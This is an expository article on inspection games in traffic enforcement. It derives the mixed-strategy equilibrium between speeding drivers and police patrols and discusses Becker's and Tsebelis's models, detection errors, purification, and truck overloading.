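# Mixed-strategy equilibria in traffic enforcement: how they are computed and why they may not be stable

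## The conflict between police and drivers, and the ideas needed to analyse it

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict over a rule. One party has to obey the rule but would gain by breaking it, and the other can check for violations, at a cost. Traffic enforcement is a common example. A driver who is late for work decides whether to speed without knowing whether there is a police patrol on the road, and the police decide whether to send one without knowing how people will drive. A driver who speeds is fined if the patrol is there, but otherwise gets to work on time without a fine. The police spend money on a patrol even if everyone keeps to the limit and there is nobody to catch.

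Drivers want to speed on exactly the days without a patrol, and the police want to patrol on exactly the days when people speed. No pair of fixed habits can satisfy both. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers a solution in which drivers speed and police patrol with certain probabilities. It is much less clear whether they would ever reach those probabilities or stay at them.

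### Players, payoffs and best responses

The game has two players: the driver and the regulator (usually the police), which decides whether to check drivers. The driver can violate the rule or comply with it, and the regulator can check or not check, so there are four possible outcomes. The political scientist Tsebelis (1989) described them from the driver's point of view in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. A driver who speeds gets a ticket if the police check and arrives on time if they don't. A driver who keeps to the limit arrives late either way, but finds this more annoying if there were no police to give a ticket.

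A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player. Suppose that speeding gains the driver 20, in saved time or whatever else the driver cares about, and that the fine is 100. A check costs the police 10, and catching a violator is worth 40 to them. (The 40 need not be revenue from fines. It can stand for safer roads, or for credit with whoever pays for the patrols.)

A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the other side does. If a check is certain, the driver's best response is to comply, since a gain of 20 doesn't cover a fine of 100. If there is certain to be no check, the best response is to speed and gain 20. The police do best to check a speeding driver, because they spend 10 and get 40, and to leave a compliant driver unchecked, which saves the 10. Kim and Kim (1995), in *System Dynamics Model For A Mixed Strategy Game Between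 Police and Driver*, state the same preferences as the conditions for the game and describe the resulting cycle, in which a patrol makes the driver slow down, the police then have no reason to patrol, and the driver speeds again once they have gone.

A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone. A pure strategy is one definite action, such as always speeding. The game has four pairs of pure strategies, and each of them fails the test:

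- The driver speeds and the police check. The driver would rather have complied.
- The driver complies and the police check. The police would rather have saved the 10.
- The driver speeds and the police don't check. The police would rather have gone out.
- The driver complies and the police don't check. The driver would rather have sped.

The police would prefer the last pair, in which drivers obey the limit without enforcement, because the roads are safe and the police spend nothing. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), a study of speeding in Finland, rules it out for the same reason: drivers who know that nobody is enforcing the limit have an incentive to break it.

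Many games have equilibria in pure strategies. The game of choosing which side of the road to drive on has two, everybody on the left and everybody on the right, because each driver wants to do what the others do. In the speeding game, the police want to check only when the driver speeds, but the driver wants to speed only when the police don't check.

The remaining option is to be unpredictable by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, the police might draw lots every morning and send out a patrol on three days in ten, on average. The probability that they check a given driver is the enforcement rate, *y*, and the probability that a driver breaks the rule is the violation rate, *x*. Few drivers decide at random whether to speed, so it is often more natural to read *x* as the share of drivers who speed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov,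 Passi and Yang, 2013) uses both readings for a large population, treating the fraction of people who violate as the probability that any one of them does. A patrol that stops a car at random is equally likely to stop a speeder whether everyone speeds on three trips in ten or three drivers in ten speed on every trip.

Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The inspection game has exactly one. A driver who expected to do better by speeding would always speed, so drivers will randomise only if speeding and complying are equally good for them. The enforcement rate therefore has to be just high enough to cancel the advantage of speeding. In the same way, the violation rate has to make checking and not checking equally good for the police. Two short formulas give both rates once the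 payoffs are known. The rates need not be small. In the mixed equilibrium that the Finnish study takes from earlier work by Bjørnskau and Elvik, drivers speed half the time.

### A fixed risk, or an opponent who reacts

Economists had a theory of the speeding driver some twenty years before Tsebelis wrote, and it did without an opponent. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, meant to cover all violations, traffic offences included, with the ordinary economic analysis of choice. On this account offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else, and only their costs and benefits differ. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so is greater than what the same time and resources would yield in some other activity. With the probability of conviction written as π, the expected utility of an offence is

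$$EU = \pi\,U(Y - p) + (1 - \pi)\,U(Y)$$

where *Y* is what the offence brings in, counting satisfaction as well as money, *p* is the fine (or the money equivalent of some other punishment), and *U* turns income into utility, a measure of how well off the person is. The first term covers the case in which the offender has to pay, and the second the case in which the offender gets away with it.

A driver who cares only about averages compares the gain from speeding with the expected fine. If the gain is 20, the fine is 100 and the police catch one speeding driver in ten, the expected fine is 10 and the driver speeds. If they catch one in two, the expected fine is 50 and the driver complies. Raising either the probability of being caught or the fine makes speeding less attractive. In Becker's model, which adds up all individuals' decisions, the total number of offences falls as either one rises.

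Attitudes to risk complicate this a little. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders react more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. Suppose the probability rises by some percentage and the fine falls by the same percentage. The expected fine stays the same but the risk is lower, so the change would deter only people who like risk. If this view is right, it implies that offenders are on balance risk lovers.

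Becker mainly wanted to work out what the state should do. In his model, the state chooses the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment to minimise a total loss, made up of the harm from offences (net of what offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the social cost of the punishments. Catching people is expensive, and wages made up 85 to 90 per cent of American police costs at the time. Heavier punishments may cost very little, particularly fines, which only transfer money. If offenders respond only to the expected punishment, the state should therefore check very rarely and punish very heavily. A fine of 1,000 for one speeding driver in a hundred produces the same expected fine as a fine of 100 for one in ten, but needs far fewer patrols.

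Throughout, the driver treats the probability as a fact about the world, and Tsebelis objected to this. Someone who has no umbrella and must decide whether to stay at home has a problem for decision theory, the theory of choice under uncertainty for a person acting alone, because the chance of rain doesn't change when people buy umbrellas. A driver who is in a hurry and wonders about the police faces another decision-maker, whose reasons for being on the road or not include what drivers are likely to do. Tsebelis called treating the second problem like the first the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after Defoe's castaway, who for years has only nature to contend with. On this view, the analyst uses probability carelessly by treating a number that results from somebody's decision like a rainfall statistic. Tsebelis also found the fallacy in work on regulation, international economic sanctions and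 organisations, and drew from the argument the surprising conclusion that a higher fine changes how often the police enforce the law in equilibrium but not how often drivers break it.

This criticism doesn't apply to Becker's account of a single driver, who can't change the patrol schedule and is right to take the risk of being caught as given. It applies when an analyst predicts what happens if all drivers slow down, because the police then have fewer people to catch and may send fewer patrols. In Becker's 1968 model, the state sets the probability of being caught deliberately, taking offenders' reactions into account, and keeps to that level of enforcement even after drivers slow down. The model doesn't include a police force that decides again each morning whether a patrol is worth its cost. The two theories therefore differ more in how they treat the regulator than in how they treat the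 driver, and which one fits a particular road depends on whether the people who send out the patrols can keep to a plan.

Tsebelis's argument drew objections almost at once. In an exchange by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game, since police and the public meet repeatedly. Peter Ordeshook thought that a two-player game couldn't adequately represent the situation, and also charged Tsebelis with technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis. The objections about repetition and the number of players could well change the conclusion about fines. But they don't justify treating the risk of being caught as fixed, because police still react to what drivers do in a longer or larger game.

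### From arms control to ticket checks

Inspection games were first studied in the early 1960s, before they were applied to traffic, to work out how to verify an arms-control treaty. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that could be either earthquakes or forbidden nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the resulting game, in which the inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections and waits for a good moment to cheat, which it does at most once.

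Research on inspection games changed as new arms-control treaties raised new problems. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, work up to 1968 concentrated on a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then introduced the problem of accounting for nuclear material despite measurement errors, and from about 1985 agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons posed new difficulties. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present the original game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit Tsebelis with first applying inspection games to criminal justice.

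When the police check a driver who is keeping to the speed limit, they lose 10 and the driver gains nothing. Traffic enforcement therefore doesn't fit the model of a zero-sum game, in which one side wins whatever the other loses, although much of the early work assumed such a game.

With these looser payoffs, the same model fits many kinds of inspection. A taxpayer decides whether to under-report income, and the tax office decides whether to audit. A trucker decides whether to overload the truck, and highway officials decide whether to open the weigh station. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a case from Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. With a single inspector, many passengers would ride without paying and the inspector would collect many fines, but if inspectors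 checked everybody, everybody would pay and a large, expensive staff would collect no fines. The incentives are circular, as they are between police and drivers. Avenhaus also suspected that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, in which case the checks were less random than the model requires.

### Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether behaviour settles there

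Nash's theorem guarantees that the speeding game has an equilibrium, but not that police and drivers will find it. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour while the other side's stays the same. This definition doesn't cover what happens after the two sides have moved away from that point.

The difference between an equilibrium and a stable equilibrium is hard to see in the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because someone who strays to the left in a country that drives on the right has an urgent reason to go back. At the equilibrium of the speeding game, however, the driver does equally well by speeding and by complying, so a driver who begins to speed more often loses nothing and has no reason to stop. The same is true of the police if they change how often they patrol.

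Suppose a few more drivers than usual speed one week. Checks now bring in more than they cost, so the police send out more patrols. Speeding is no longer worth the risk, and drivers slow down, perhaps to well below the old violation rate. The patrols then find little, so the police cut them back, and after a while drivers notice and start speeding again. Both sides have responded sensibly to each other, yet the violation and patrol rates have circled the equilibrium without settling at it.

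An equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance. In the speeding game, stability depends on the payoffs and also on how people adjust, including how quickly they react and what they know about the other side. Kim and Kim criticised Tsebelis's analysis because the equilibrium formulas leave out this process of adjustment. If it takes a long time and behaviour keeps swinging back and forth, the players may give up on mixed strategies before they reach equilibrium. A survey of speeds in any one week could then find far more or far fewer violations than the equilibrium rate, without either side having made a mistake.

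## Writing down the payoffs and computing the equilibrium

To judge whether drivers violate more or less often than in equilibrium, we compute the equilibrium rate from a four-cell payoff table and two equations. The equations are easy, and most of the work is deciding which numbers belong in the table.

### Filling in the table

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) defines the payoffs with four positive quantities. The driver gains *g* from a violation and loses *p* if caught. The regulator loses *k* on each check and gains *r* for catching a violator. A driver who complies gets 0, and so does a regulator who doesn't check.

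| | Regulator checks | Regulator doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver violates** | driver *g* − *p*, regulator *r* − *k* | driver *g*, regulator 0 |
| **Driver complies** | driver 0, regulator −*k* | driver 0, regulator 0 |

The numbers have to meet two conditions. The loss *p* must exceed the gain *g*, because otherwise even a certain check wouldn't deter anybody. The reward *r* must exceed the cost *k*, because otherwise a check wouldn't pay even if every driver were speeding. The running example has *g* = 20, *p* = 100, *k* = 10 and *r* = 40, so it meets both. The next table shows how much one side would gain by leaving each of the four cells:

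| Outcome | Driver gets | Regulator gets | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, check | −80 | 30 | the driver, 80 by complying |
| Violation, no check | 20 | 0 | the regulator, 30 by checking |
| Compliance, check | 0 | −10 | the regulator, 10 by not checking |
| Compliance, no check | 0 | 0 | the driver, 20 by violating |

In symbols, the amounts in the last column are *p* − *g*, *r* − *k*, *k* and *g*. All four are positive when the two conditions hold, so no cell is an equilibrium.

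The loss *p* can be larger than the fine. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, a violator who is caught pays the fine and also forfeits the profit from the violation. If speeding saves a driver time worth 20, and a police stop takes that time back, a fine of 80 makes *p* equal to 100.

The regulator's payoff without a check is zero even when the driver speeds, because harm that occurs with or without a check doesn't affect the equilibrium. Suppose the regulator values the harm from each violation at 50. Its payoffs when the driver violates then fall from 30 to −20 with a check and from 0 to −50 without one, and its best outcome is now the one in which drivers comply and nobody checks them. Checking a violator is still better than not checking by 30, checking a compliant driver is still worse by 10, and the calculation uses only these differences. But harm that a check prevents, for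 example by making the driver slow down for the rest of the trip, belongs in *r*. Kolokoltsov and colleagues count both the avoided loss and the fine as gains to an inspector who catches a violator.

### Solving for the two rates

Suppose drivers violate with probability *x*. A check then catches a violator with probability *x*, which is worth *r* − *k*, and otherwise finds a compliant driver and costs *k*. On average, a check brings the regulator

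$$x(r-k)+(1-x)(-k)=xr-k$$

Not checking brings 0. The regulator will mix the two actions only if they are equally good, which requires *xr* = *k*.

If the regulator checks with probability *y*, a driver who violates gets on average

$$y(g-p)+(1-y)g=g-yp$$

Complying brings 0, so drivers will mix only if *yp* = *g*. The equilibrium rates are therefore

$$x^*=\frac{k}{r}=\frac{10}{40}=0.25,\qquad y^*=\frac{g}{p}=\frac{20}{100}=0.2$$

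Drivers violate a quarter of the time and the police check one driver in five. Putting the two rates back into the table confirms that neither side can do better:

- Driver violates: 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 20 = 0
- Driver complies: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0
- Regulator checks: 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−10) = 0
- Regulator doesn't check: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0 = 0

In 1,000 trips there are 250 violations and 200 checks. The police can't see who is speeding before they check, so 50 of the 200 checks catch a violator and 150 find nothing. The checks cost 2,000 and the 50 catches are worth 2,000. The drivers gain 5,000 from their 250 violations and lose 5,000 from the 50 catches.

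No other pair of rates is an equilibrium. If drivers violated more than a quarter of the time, the police would gain on average from each check and would check everybody, but then nobody would violate. If drivers violated less than a quarter of the time, the police would never check, and then everybody would violate. The violation rate must therefore be exactly 0.25. Drivers mix only if they are indifferent between violating and complying, so the enforcement rate must be exactly 0.2.

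Both sides' payoffs average zero in equilibrium, the same as if drivers always complied and the police did no enforcement. But if we count a harm of 50 from each violation, the regulator loses 12.5 per trip in equilibrium, while it would lose nothing if drivers complied without enforcement.

Avenhaus used the same procedure for the Munich ticket inspectors. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare and risks the fine, so the equilibrium check rate is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty. The transport authority collects the fine when it catches a fare dodger, so the equilibrium share of fare dodgers is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Avenhaus reports that the Munich check rate roughly agreed with the formula, but the dodging rate did not. In equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. The Munich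 fines covered only about half of it, so inspectors must have been finding fare dodgers about half as often as the formula predicts. Avenhaus blamed passengers recognising the inspectors, and inspection plans that took too little account of how often, when and for how long different people travel.

### Any eight payoffs

The zeros in the table are a convenience. Tsebelis allowed all eight payoffs to be different, and Kim and Kim reproduce the resulting formulas. Let the driver's payoffs be *a*₁ for a violation with a check, *b*₁ for a violation without one, *c*₁ for compliance with a check and *d*₁ for compliance without one, and let *a*₂, *b*₂, *c*₂ and *d*₂ be the regulator's payoffs in the same four cells. If *c*₁ > *a*₁, *b*₁ > *d*₁, *a*₂ > *b*₂ and *d*₂ > *c*₂, the only equilibrium is

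$$x^*=\frac{d_2-c_2}{(a_2-b_2)+(d_2-c_2)},\qquad y^*=\frac{b_1-d_1}{(b_1-d_1)+(c_1-a_1)}$$

The gain *g* is *b*₁ − *d*₁, the advantage of violating when there is no check. The loss *p* is *g* + (*c*₁ − *a*₁), where *c*₁ − *a*₁ is the advantage of complying when there is a check. For the regulator, *k* is *d*₂ − *c*₂, and *r* is *k* + *a*₂ − *b*₂.

Kim and Kim rank the outcomes from 1 to 4. The driver gets 1 for speeding past a patrol, 4 for speeding with no patrol, 3 for complying in front of a patrol and 2 for complying with no patrol. Complying is worth less without a patrol because the driver is annoyed at arriving late for no reason. The police get 4, 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. So *g* = 4 − 2 = 2 and *p* = 2 + (3 − 1) = 4, which gives an enforcement rate of 0.5. For the police, *k* = 3 − 2 = 1 and *r* = 1 + (4 − 1) = 4, so drivers violate a quarter of the time, as in the running example.

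The equilibrium rates are only as accurate as the payoff differences used to compute them. Ranking the payoffs is enough to show that the equilibrium must be mixed, but not to calculate the rates. If the driver's payoff for speeding past a patrol were −6 instead of 1, the ranking would be the same, but the enforcement rate would fall from 0.5 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

### Why each rate depends on the other side's payoffs

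The formula for the violation rate contains only the regulator's cost and reward, not the driver's gain and loss, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

This is because the driver's average payoff from a violation, *g* − *yp*, doesn't depend on the violation rate *x*. It determines how often the police must check for drivers to be willing to mix. At that enforcement rate, drivers do equally well at any violation rate, so their payoffs don't determine the equilibrium value of 0.25. That value comes from the regulator's average payoff from a check, *xr* − *k*, which depends on *x* and must be zero in equilibrium. A check that costs 10 and brings in 40 when it succeeds breaks even if it succeeds one time in four.

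The same thing happens in games unrelated to crime. The economist Eric Rasmusen's teaching notes, *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (1993), describe a government that wants to help a pauper only if the pauper looks for work, and a pauper who would rather not look if the aid is coming anyway. The government gets 3 from aiding a pauper who looks for work, −1 from aiding one who doesn't, −1 from refusing aid to one who does and 0 from refusing it to one who doesn't. If the pauper looks for work with probability *w*, the government's average payoff is 4*w* − 1 from giving aid and −*w* from refusing it. These are equal at *w* = 0.2, so the pauper looks for work 20 per cent of the time in equilibrium. How much the pauper dislikes work does not affect that figure, although it does determine how often the government gives aid.

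In equilibrium, the two rates must leave each side indifferent between its options, since otherwise one side would have a reason to change. Textbooks often describe this as each player choosing a probability that makes the opponent indifferent, and Ishikawa and Fontanari use that wording too. But no one speeds in order to make the police indifferent, and the condition doesn't explain how the rates come to satisfy it.

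Tsebelis's claim that a higher fine leaves the violation rate unchanged depends on this separation of the two sides' payoffs. The separation fails if the police keep the fines they collect, as the Munich transport authority did, because the fine is then part of *r* as well as *p* and appears in both formulas.

### When the formulas stop working

Suppose the fine drops so low that *p* = 15. A driver who gains 20 from speeding is still 5 ahead after being fined, so all drivers speed however many patrols there are. The police gain 30 from each check of a speeding driver, so they check everybody. This is a pure equilibrium. The formula for *y** gives 20/15, or 1.33, which can't be a probability.

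If a catch is worth only 8 to the police and a check costs 10, checking isn't worthwhile even when every driver is speeding. The police never check and everybody violates, which is also a pure equilibrium. The formula for *x** gives 10/8 = 1.25. A rate above 1 in either formula means that the game has no mixed equilibrium. A rate of exactly 1 means that there is a range of equilibria. If *p* = *g*, the police check everybody, and any violation rate from *k*/*r* up to 1 is an equilibrium. If *r* = *k*, everybody violates, and any enforcement rate from 0 up to *g*/*p* is an equilibrium.

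Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves both kinds of result for an agency that inspects people who can choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Franckx assumes that the agency benefits from a catch in ways such as better career prospects for its staff or moral satisfaction, and not from the fines. If inspection costs more than catching even the worst offence is worth to the agency, it never inspects and people spend nothing on compliance, whatever the fines. If the fines make some level of non-compliance the cheapest choice when inspection is certain, and inspecting at that level is worth the cost, everybody chooses that level and the agency inspects everybody.

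The extra levels also matter for mixed equilibria. Suppose drivers can comply, speed heavily with the payoffs of the running example, or speed slightly for a gain of 12 and a fine of 30. Catching a slight speeder is worth only 5 to the police, half the cost of a check. In the only equilibrium, six drivers in seven speed slightly, one in seven speeds heavily, and nobody complies. A catch is then worth 10 on average, so a check breaks even. The police check about 11.4 per cent of drivers, which gives both kinds of speeding an expected payoff of about 8.6. This fits Franckx's general result that a person who mixes does so between an offence that is worth an inspection and a choice that isn't. The two-by-two table can't represent mixing between slight and heavy speeding because it treats everything short of a serious violation as compliance.

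### Checks that miss violations

A patrol may miss a violation. The driver may brake in time, or the speed gun may fail. Let *d* be the probability that a check detects a violation if there is one. A violator now loses *p* in only a fraction *d* of checks, so the expected loss from a check is *dp*, and the expected reward to the regulator from checking a violator is *dr*. The rest of the derivation is the same, and the equilibrium becomes

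$$x^*=\frac{k}{dr},\qquad y^*=\frac{g}{dp}$$

provided that *dp* > *g* and *dr* > *k*. Kolokoltsov and colleagues state the result in this form, with the profit from a violation plus the fine standing for both *p* and *r*, and suggest reading the detection probability as the efficiency of inspection.

If checks detect only half of violations, both rates in the running example double. Drivers violate half the time, and the police check 40 per cent of drivers. A violator's chance of getting caught is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as before, because drivers care only about that product. The police make up for missed violations with more checks, which are worthwhile only if there are more violators to find.

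The conditions also set a minimum detection rate for checks. Drivers mix only if *d* is above *g*/*p* = 0.2, and the police only if *d* is above *k*/*r* = 0.25. If checks detect fewer than one violation in four, the police do best to stop checking, and everybody violates. At 24 per cent detection, drivers who were sure of being checked would still be deterred, since their expected loss of 24 exceeds their gain of 20, but the police would do better not to check.

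Checks can also produce false alarms. If a faulty camera fines a compliant driver with probability *e*, the payoff from complying falls from 0 to −*y*·*e*·*p*. This weakens the incentive to comply, so the enforcement rate has to rise to *g*/((*d* − *e*)*p*). With *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the rate is 0.25, compared with 0.22 without false alarms.

For the regulator, a false alarm can act as an inspection cost. Avenhaus analysed an arms-control inspector with no direct inspection costs. If there are no false alarms and inspections miss few enough violations, the inspected state complies. If false alarms are possible and harm the inspector, certain compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector who was sure of compliance would rather not inspect than risk the embarrassment of a false alarm.

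### What the probabilities can mean

A police force can implement an enforcement rate of 0.2 by assigning its patrols by lot. Software exists for more complicated versions of this, though drivers have none for their side of the game. Borndörfer, Omont and colleagues (2012) computed mixed strategies for inspectors who enforce the truck toll on German motorways. Their program computes how to distribute inspectors randomly over the network to maximise toll revenue, and another version minimises the number of evaders.

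If the violation rate is a share of the population, 250 of every 1,000 drivers might always speed and 750 never. Ishikawa and Fontanari treat both rates as shares, with *x* as the proportion of citizens who commit a crime and *y* as the proportion of inspectors who inspect. In their simulations every citizen who plays meets an inspector, so the share of active inspectors equals the citizen's risk of a check. On a road with one patrol for every ten thousand cars, a driver's risk is tiny even when every patrol is out checking, so *y* has to be the share of drivers whom the police check.

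The population reading doesn't explain why these 250 drivers speed and the others don't. If all drivers gain 20 and face the same risk, speeding and complying are equally good for each of them. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, showed how such a split can arise if people's payoffs differ slightly and each person knows only their own. Each person then has a definite best action, but their behaviour looks random to an opponent who can't see the differences. Game theorists call this purification because pure strategies replace the mixed one.

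Suppose drivers' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 40, so that the average is still 20. A driver speeds if the gain exceeds the expected loss of 100*y*. The share of drivers who speed is

$$x=\frac{40-100y}{40}$$

The police still mix only if *x* = 0.25, which requires 100*y* = 30. They therefore check 30 per cent of drivers. Only drivers who gain more than 30 from a violation commit one, and everybody else has a clear reason to comply.

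The violation rate is the same as before, but the enforcement rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The police now have to deter all but the quarter of drivers who gain most from violating. They must therefore make the borderline driver indifferent, rather than the average driver, and the borderline driver gains 30. Using the average gain in *g*/*p* would predict too few checks. Violators also now benefit overall, since they gain 35 on average and expect to lose 30.

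The gap closes as drivers become more alike. If gains are spread evenly from 20 − *s* to 20 + *s*, the borderline gain is 20 + *s*/2. The enforcement rate is then 0.3 for *s* = 20 and 0.21 for *s* = 2, and as *s* approaches 0 it approaches 0.2, its value in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria can be approximated this way in all but some exceptional games.

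The police can also have private reasons. Suppose an officer's cost of making a check is spread evenly between 5 and 15, depending on what else there is to do that day. An officer then checks if the cost is below 40*x*, and a driver speeds if the gain is above 100*y*. In equilibrium, the violation rate is about 0.205 and the enforcement rate is about 0.318. Nobody randomizes, and only people exactly at a threshold are indifferent. The violation rate is below 0.25 because the officer at the threshold has a cost of about 8.2, not the average of 10. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, studied a police game in which each side lacks information about the other, and again found that penalties change police behaviour and not crime. But in this example, doubling *p* would lower the violation rate to about 0.167, so his result can't hold for every kind of private information.

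This works only if the differences are hidden from the police. If the police could tell which drivers were in the greatest hurry, they would play a separate game with each group and check a group with a gain of 30 three times as often as one with a gain of 10. Avenhaus mentions a similar result from arms control, that inspectors should concentrate on the places where cheating is most profitable and that violators concentrate there too.

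A single day's count of speeding cars can't distinguish these readings, because the average rates may be identical, but tracking the same number plates for several months could show whether the same drivers speed each time. If drivers really randomise, most will speed on roughly a quarter of their trips. If their gains from speeding differ in a lasting way, the same quarter of drivers will speed every time. If their gains change from day to day, because someone is late on Monday but not on Tuesday, the record would look much like randomising even though every choice had a reason.

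### Trucks and weigh stations

In *Enforcement of Highway Weight Regulations*, Hildebrand, Prentice and Lipnowski (1990) applied the game to overloaded trucks. They assumed that truckers and highway officials both randomise, and used the model to estimate how many truckers would comply at a given level of fines and enforcement effort.

Trucking is a convenient case because the gain from overloading is a sum of money. Heyes, in *Market Structure, Regulatory Externalities and the Overloading of Trucks*, quotes American figures from 1982 showing that a load of 52,000 pounds earned $2,700 and one of 62,000 pounds earned $3,100. The extra five tons added almost nothing to the cost of hauling, which rose from 90.3 to 90.5 cents a mile when the cargo went from 20 tons to 25. So if the lighter load is the heaviest legal one, *g* is a little under $400. Suppose the fine is $2,000, weighing a truck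 costs $15, and catching an overloaded one is worth $150 to the highway authority. In equilibrium, officials weigh about one truck in five, and one truck in ten is overloaded.

The reward is harder to measure than the gain. Engineers use a rule of thumb that road damage rises with the fourth power of axle weight, so a truck 20 per cent over the limit does about twice the damage of one at the limit. Heyes cites an estimate that the 13 per cent of loaded trucks over the limit caused 98 per cent of highway damage in Saskatchewan. If that 13 per cent were the equilibrium violation rate, *k*/*r* would be 0.13 and a catch would be worth nearly eight times the cost of weighing a truck. But this calculation infers the reward by assuming that truckers and officials had reached equilibrium.

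A trucking company also differs from a motorist in size. Heyes assumes that the authorities inspect more often when they see more overloading. A company with many trucks on a route then has a reason to overload fewer of them, because each overloaded truck leads to more inspections of the others. Suppose the inspection rate is 0.8 times the share of overloaded trucks, and take *g* = 20 and *p* = 100 again. An owner with a single truck ignores the effect on inspections, and if every owner has only one truck, overloading settles at 25 per cent and inspections at 20 per cent, as before. If one company runs every truck on the route, overloading falls to 12.5 per cent and inspections to 10 per cent. With four equal companies, the rates are 20 and 16 per cent. The formula *y** = *g*/*p* therefore holds only if each driver is too small to affect enforcement, which is a safe assumption for private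 cars. Heyes cites a Texas study in which large carriers seldom broke the weight limits and small independent operators often did. This agrees with the model, although the small operators may have overloaded because they were shorter of money.

If all truckers had the same positive gain *g* from overloading, all of them would overload on a day when they knew the weigh station was closed. If their gains differ, some may still keep to the limit, for instance because their cargo fills the trailer before it reaches the legal weight. Counting overloaded trucks during a long, well-known closure would therefore give a rough idea of how many truckers stand to gain from overloading.

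## Working out what a higher fine or a cheaper check changes

The two formulas, *x** = *k*/*r* and *y** = *g*/*p*, can also be used to predict the effect of a policy change. Suppose a government doubles the fine, so that a driver who gets caught loses 200 instead of 100. The equilibrium enforcement rate falls from 0.2 to 20/200 = 0.1, so the police make half as many checks. Drivers speed as often as before, because the fine isn't in the formula for the violation rate, which stays at 10/40 = 0.25.

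The next table compares this with three other changes, each on its own:

| Change | Violation rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Fine rises from 100 to 200 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Gain from speeding falls from 20 to 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a check falls from 10 to 5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Reward for a catch rises from 40 to 80 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Cheaper checks reduce speeding in equilibrium without changing how often the police check. If a new camera halves the cost of a check, a check breaks even when one driver in eight is speeding, so the police would keep adding checks as long as more drivers than that were speeding. Drivers' payoffs are unchanged, so they are still indifferent between speeding and obeying the limit when the chance of a check is one in five.

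With the higher fine, there are still 250 violations in 1,000 trips, but the police make 100 checks instead of 200 and spend 1,000 instead of 2,000. They catch 25 drivers instead of 50, but each pays twice as much, so drivers still pay 5,000 in total. The higher fine would therefore help a government that wanted fewer patrols with the same number of accidents, but not one that wanted fewer accidents.

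### Tsebelis's theorems

Tsebelis proved in 1989 that, for any payoffs that lead to a mixed equilibrium, a higher penalty leaves the equilibrium frequency of violations unchanged and lowers the equilibrium frequency of enforcement. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) restates both theorems. In the version with eight payoffs, the penalty affects only *a*₁, which appears only in the formula for the enforcement rate. A higher penalty makes the denominator of that formula larger.

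A year later, Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied the argument to crime in general, under four axioms. He extended it from higher penalties to better social conditions, which might, for example, give people more to lose by offending. In the two-by-two game, that changes only the offender's payoffs, so it has the same effect as a higher fine. Tsebelis concluded that reducing crime in equilibrium requires changing the payoffs of the police.

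Drivers react strongly to a higher fine, but the police then undo the effect by reacting to the drivers. Suppose the fine doubles overnight while the police go on checking one driver in five. A violation now brings 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −20 on average, so drivers slow down. Fewer than one check in four then catches a speeder, so the police lose money on patrols and cut them back. Once they check only one driver in ten, drivers again do as well by speeding as by complying.

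The theorems don't establish all of this story, because they compare two equilibria and don't describe the path between them. Speeding may fall for a while after fines rise, and it returns to a quarter only if behaviour settles at the new equilibrium. Experimenters have tested the claim on volunteers in the laboratory, where they can change only the fine.

The argument also requires that the police gain nothing from a larger fine, that each check costs them the same however many they make, and that they can make as many checks as they like. Most of the later dispute was about whether these conditions hold and how much changes if they don't.

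### Repeated games and third players

In the exchange published by Bianco and colleagues, Bianco wanted the model to include repetition, but repetition alone may change little. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, study a long-lived regulator that meets a new potential offender in each period. Everyone can see past convictions. In the basic version, the equilibrium of the one-period game recurs every period, and past convictions have no effect on offending.

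The fine can affect the number of violations if the police have to pay extra to start inspecting after a break, for example to train staff. Suppose a check costs 10 and starting up costs another 10. If the game were played for a single day, the violation rate would be 20/40 = 0.5 when drivers knew that the police had not inspected the day before, and 10/40 = 0.25 when they knew that the police had. In the long game, everyone learns from a conviction that the police are probably still inspecting, and offending stays low for some time afterwards. The fine doesn't enter the calculation of either rate, but it can affect how often each one applies. If a higher fine leads the police to check less, they also catch fewer people, so these periods of low offending become less frequent. Raising the fine could therefore even increase the average number of violations.

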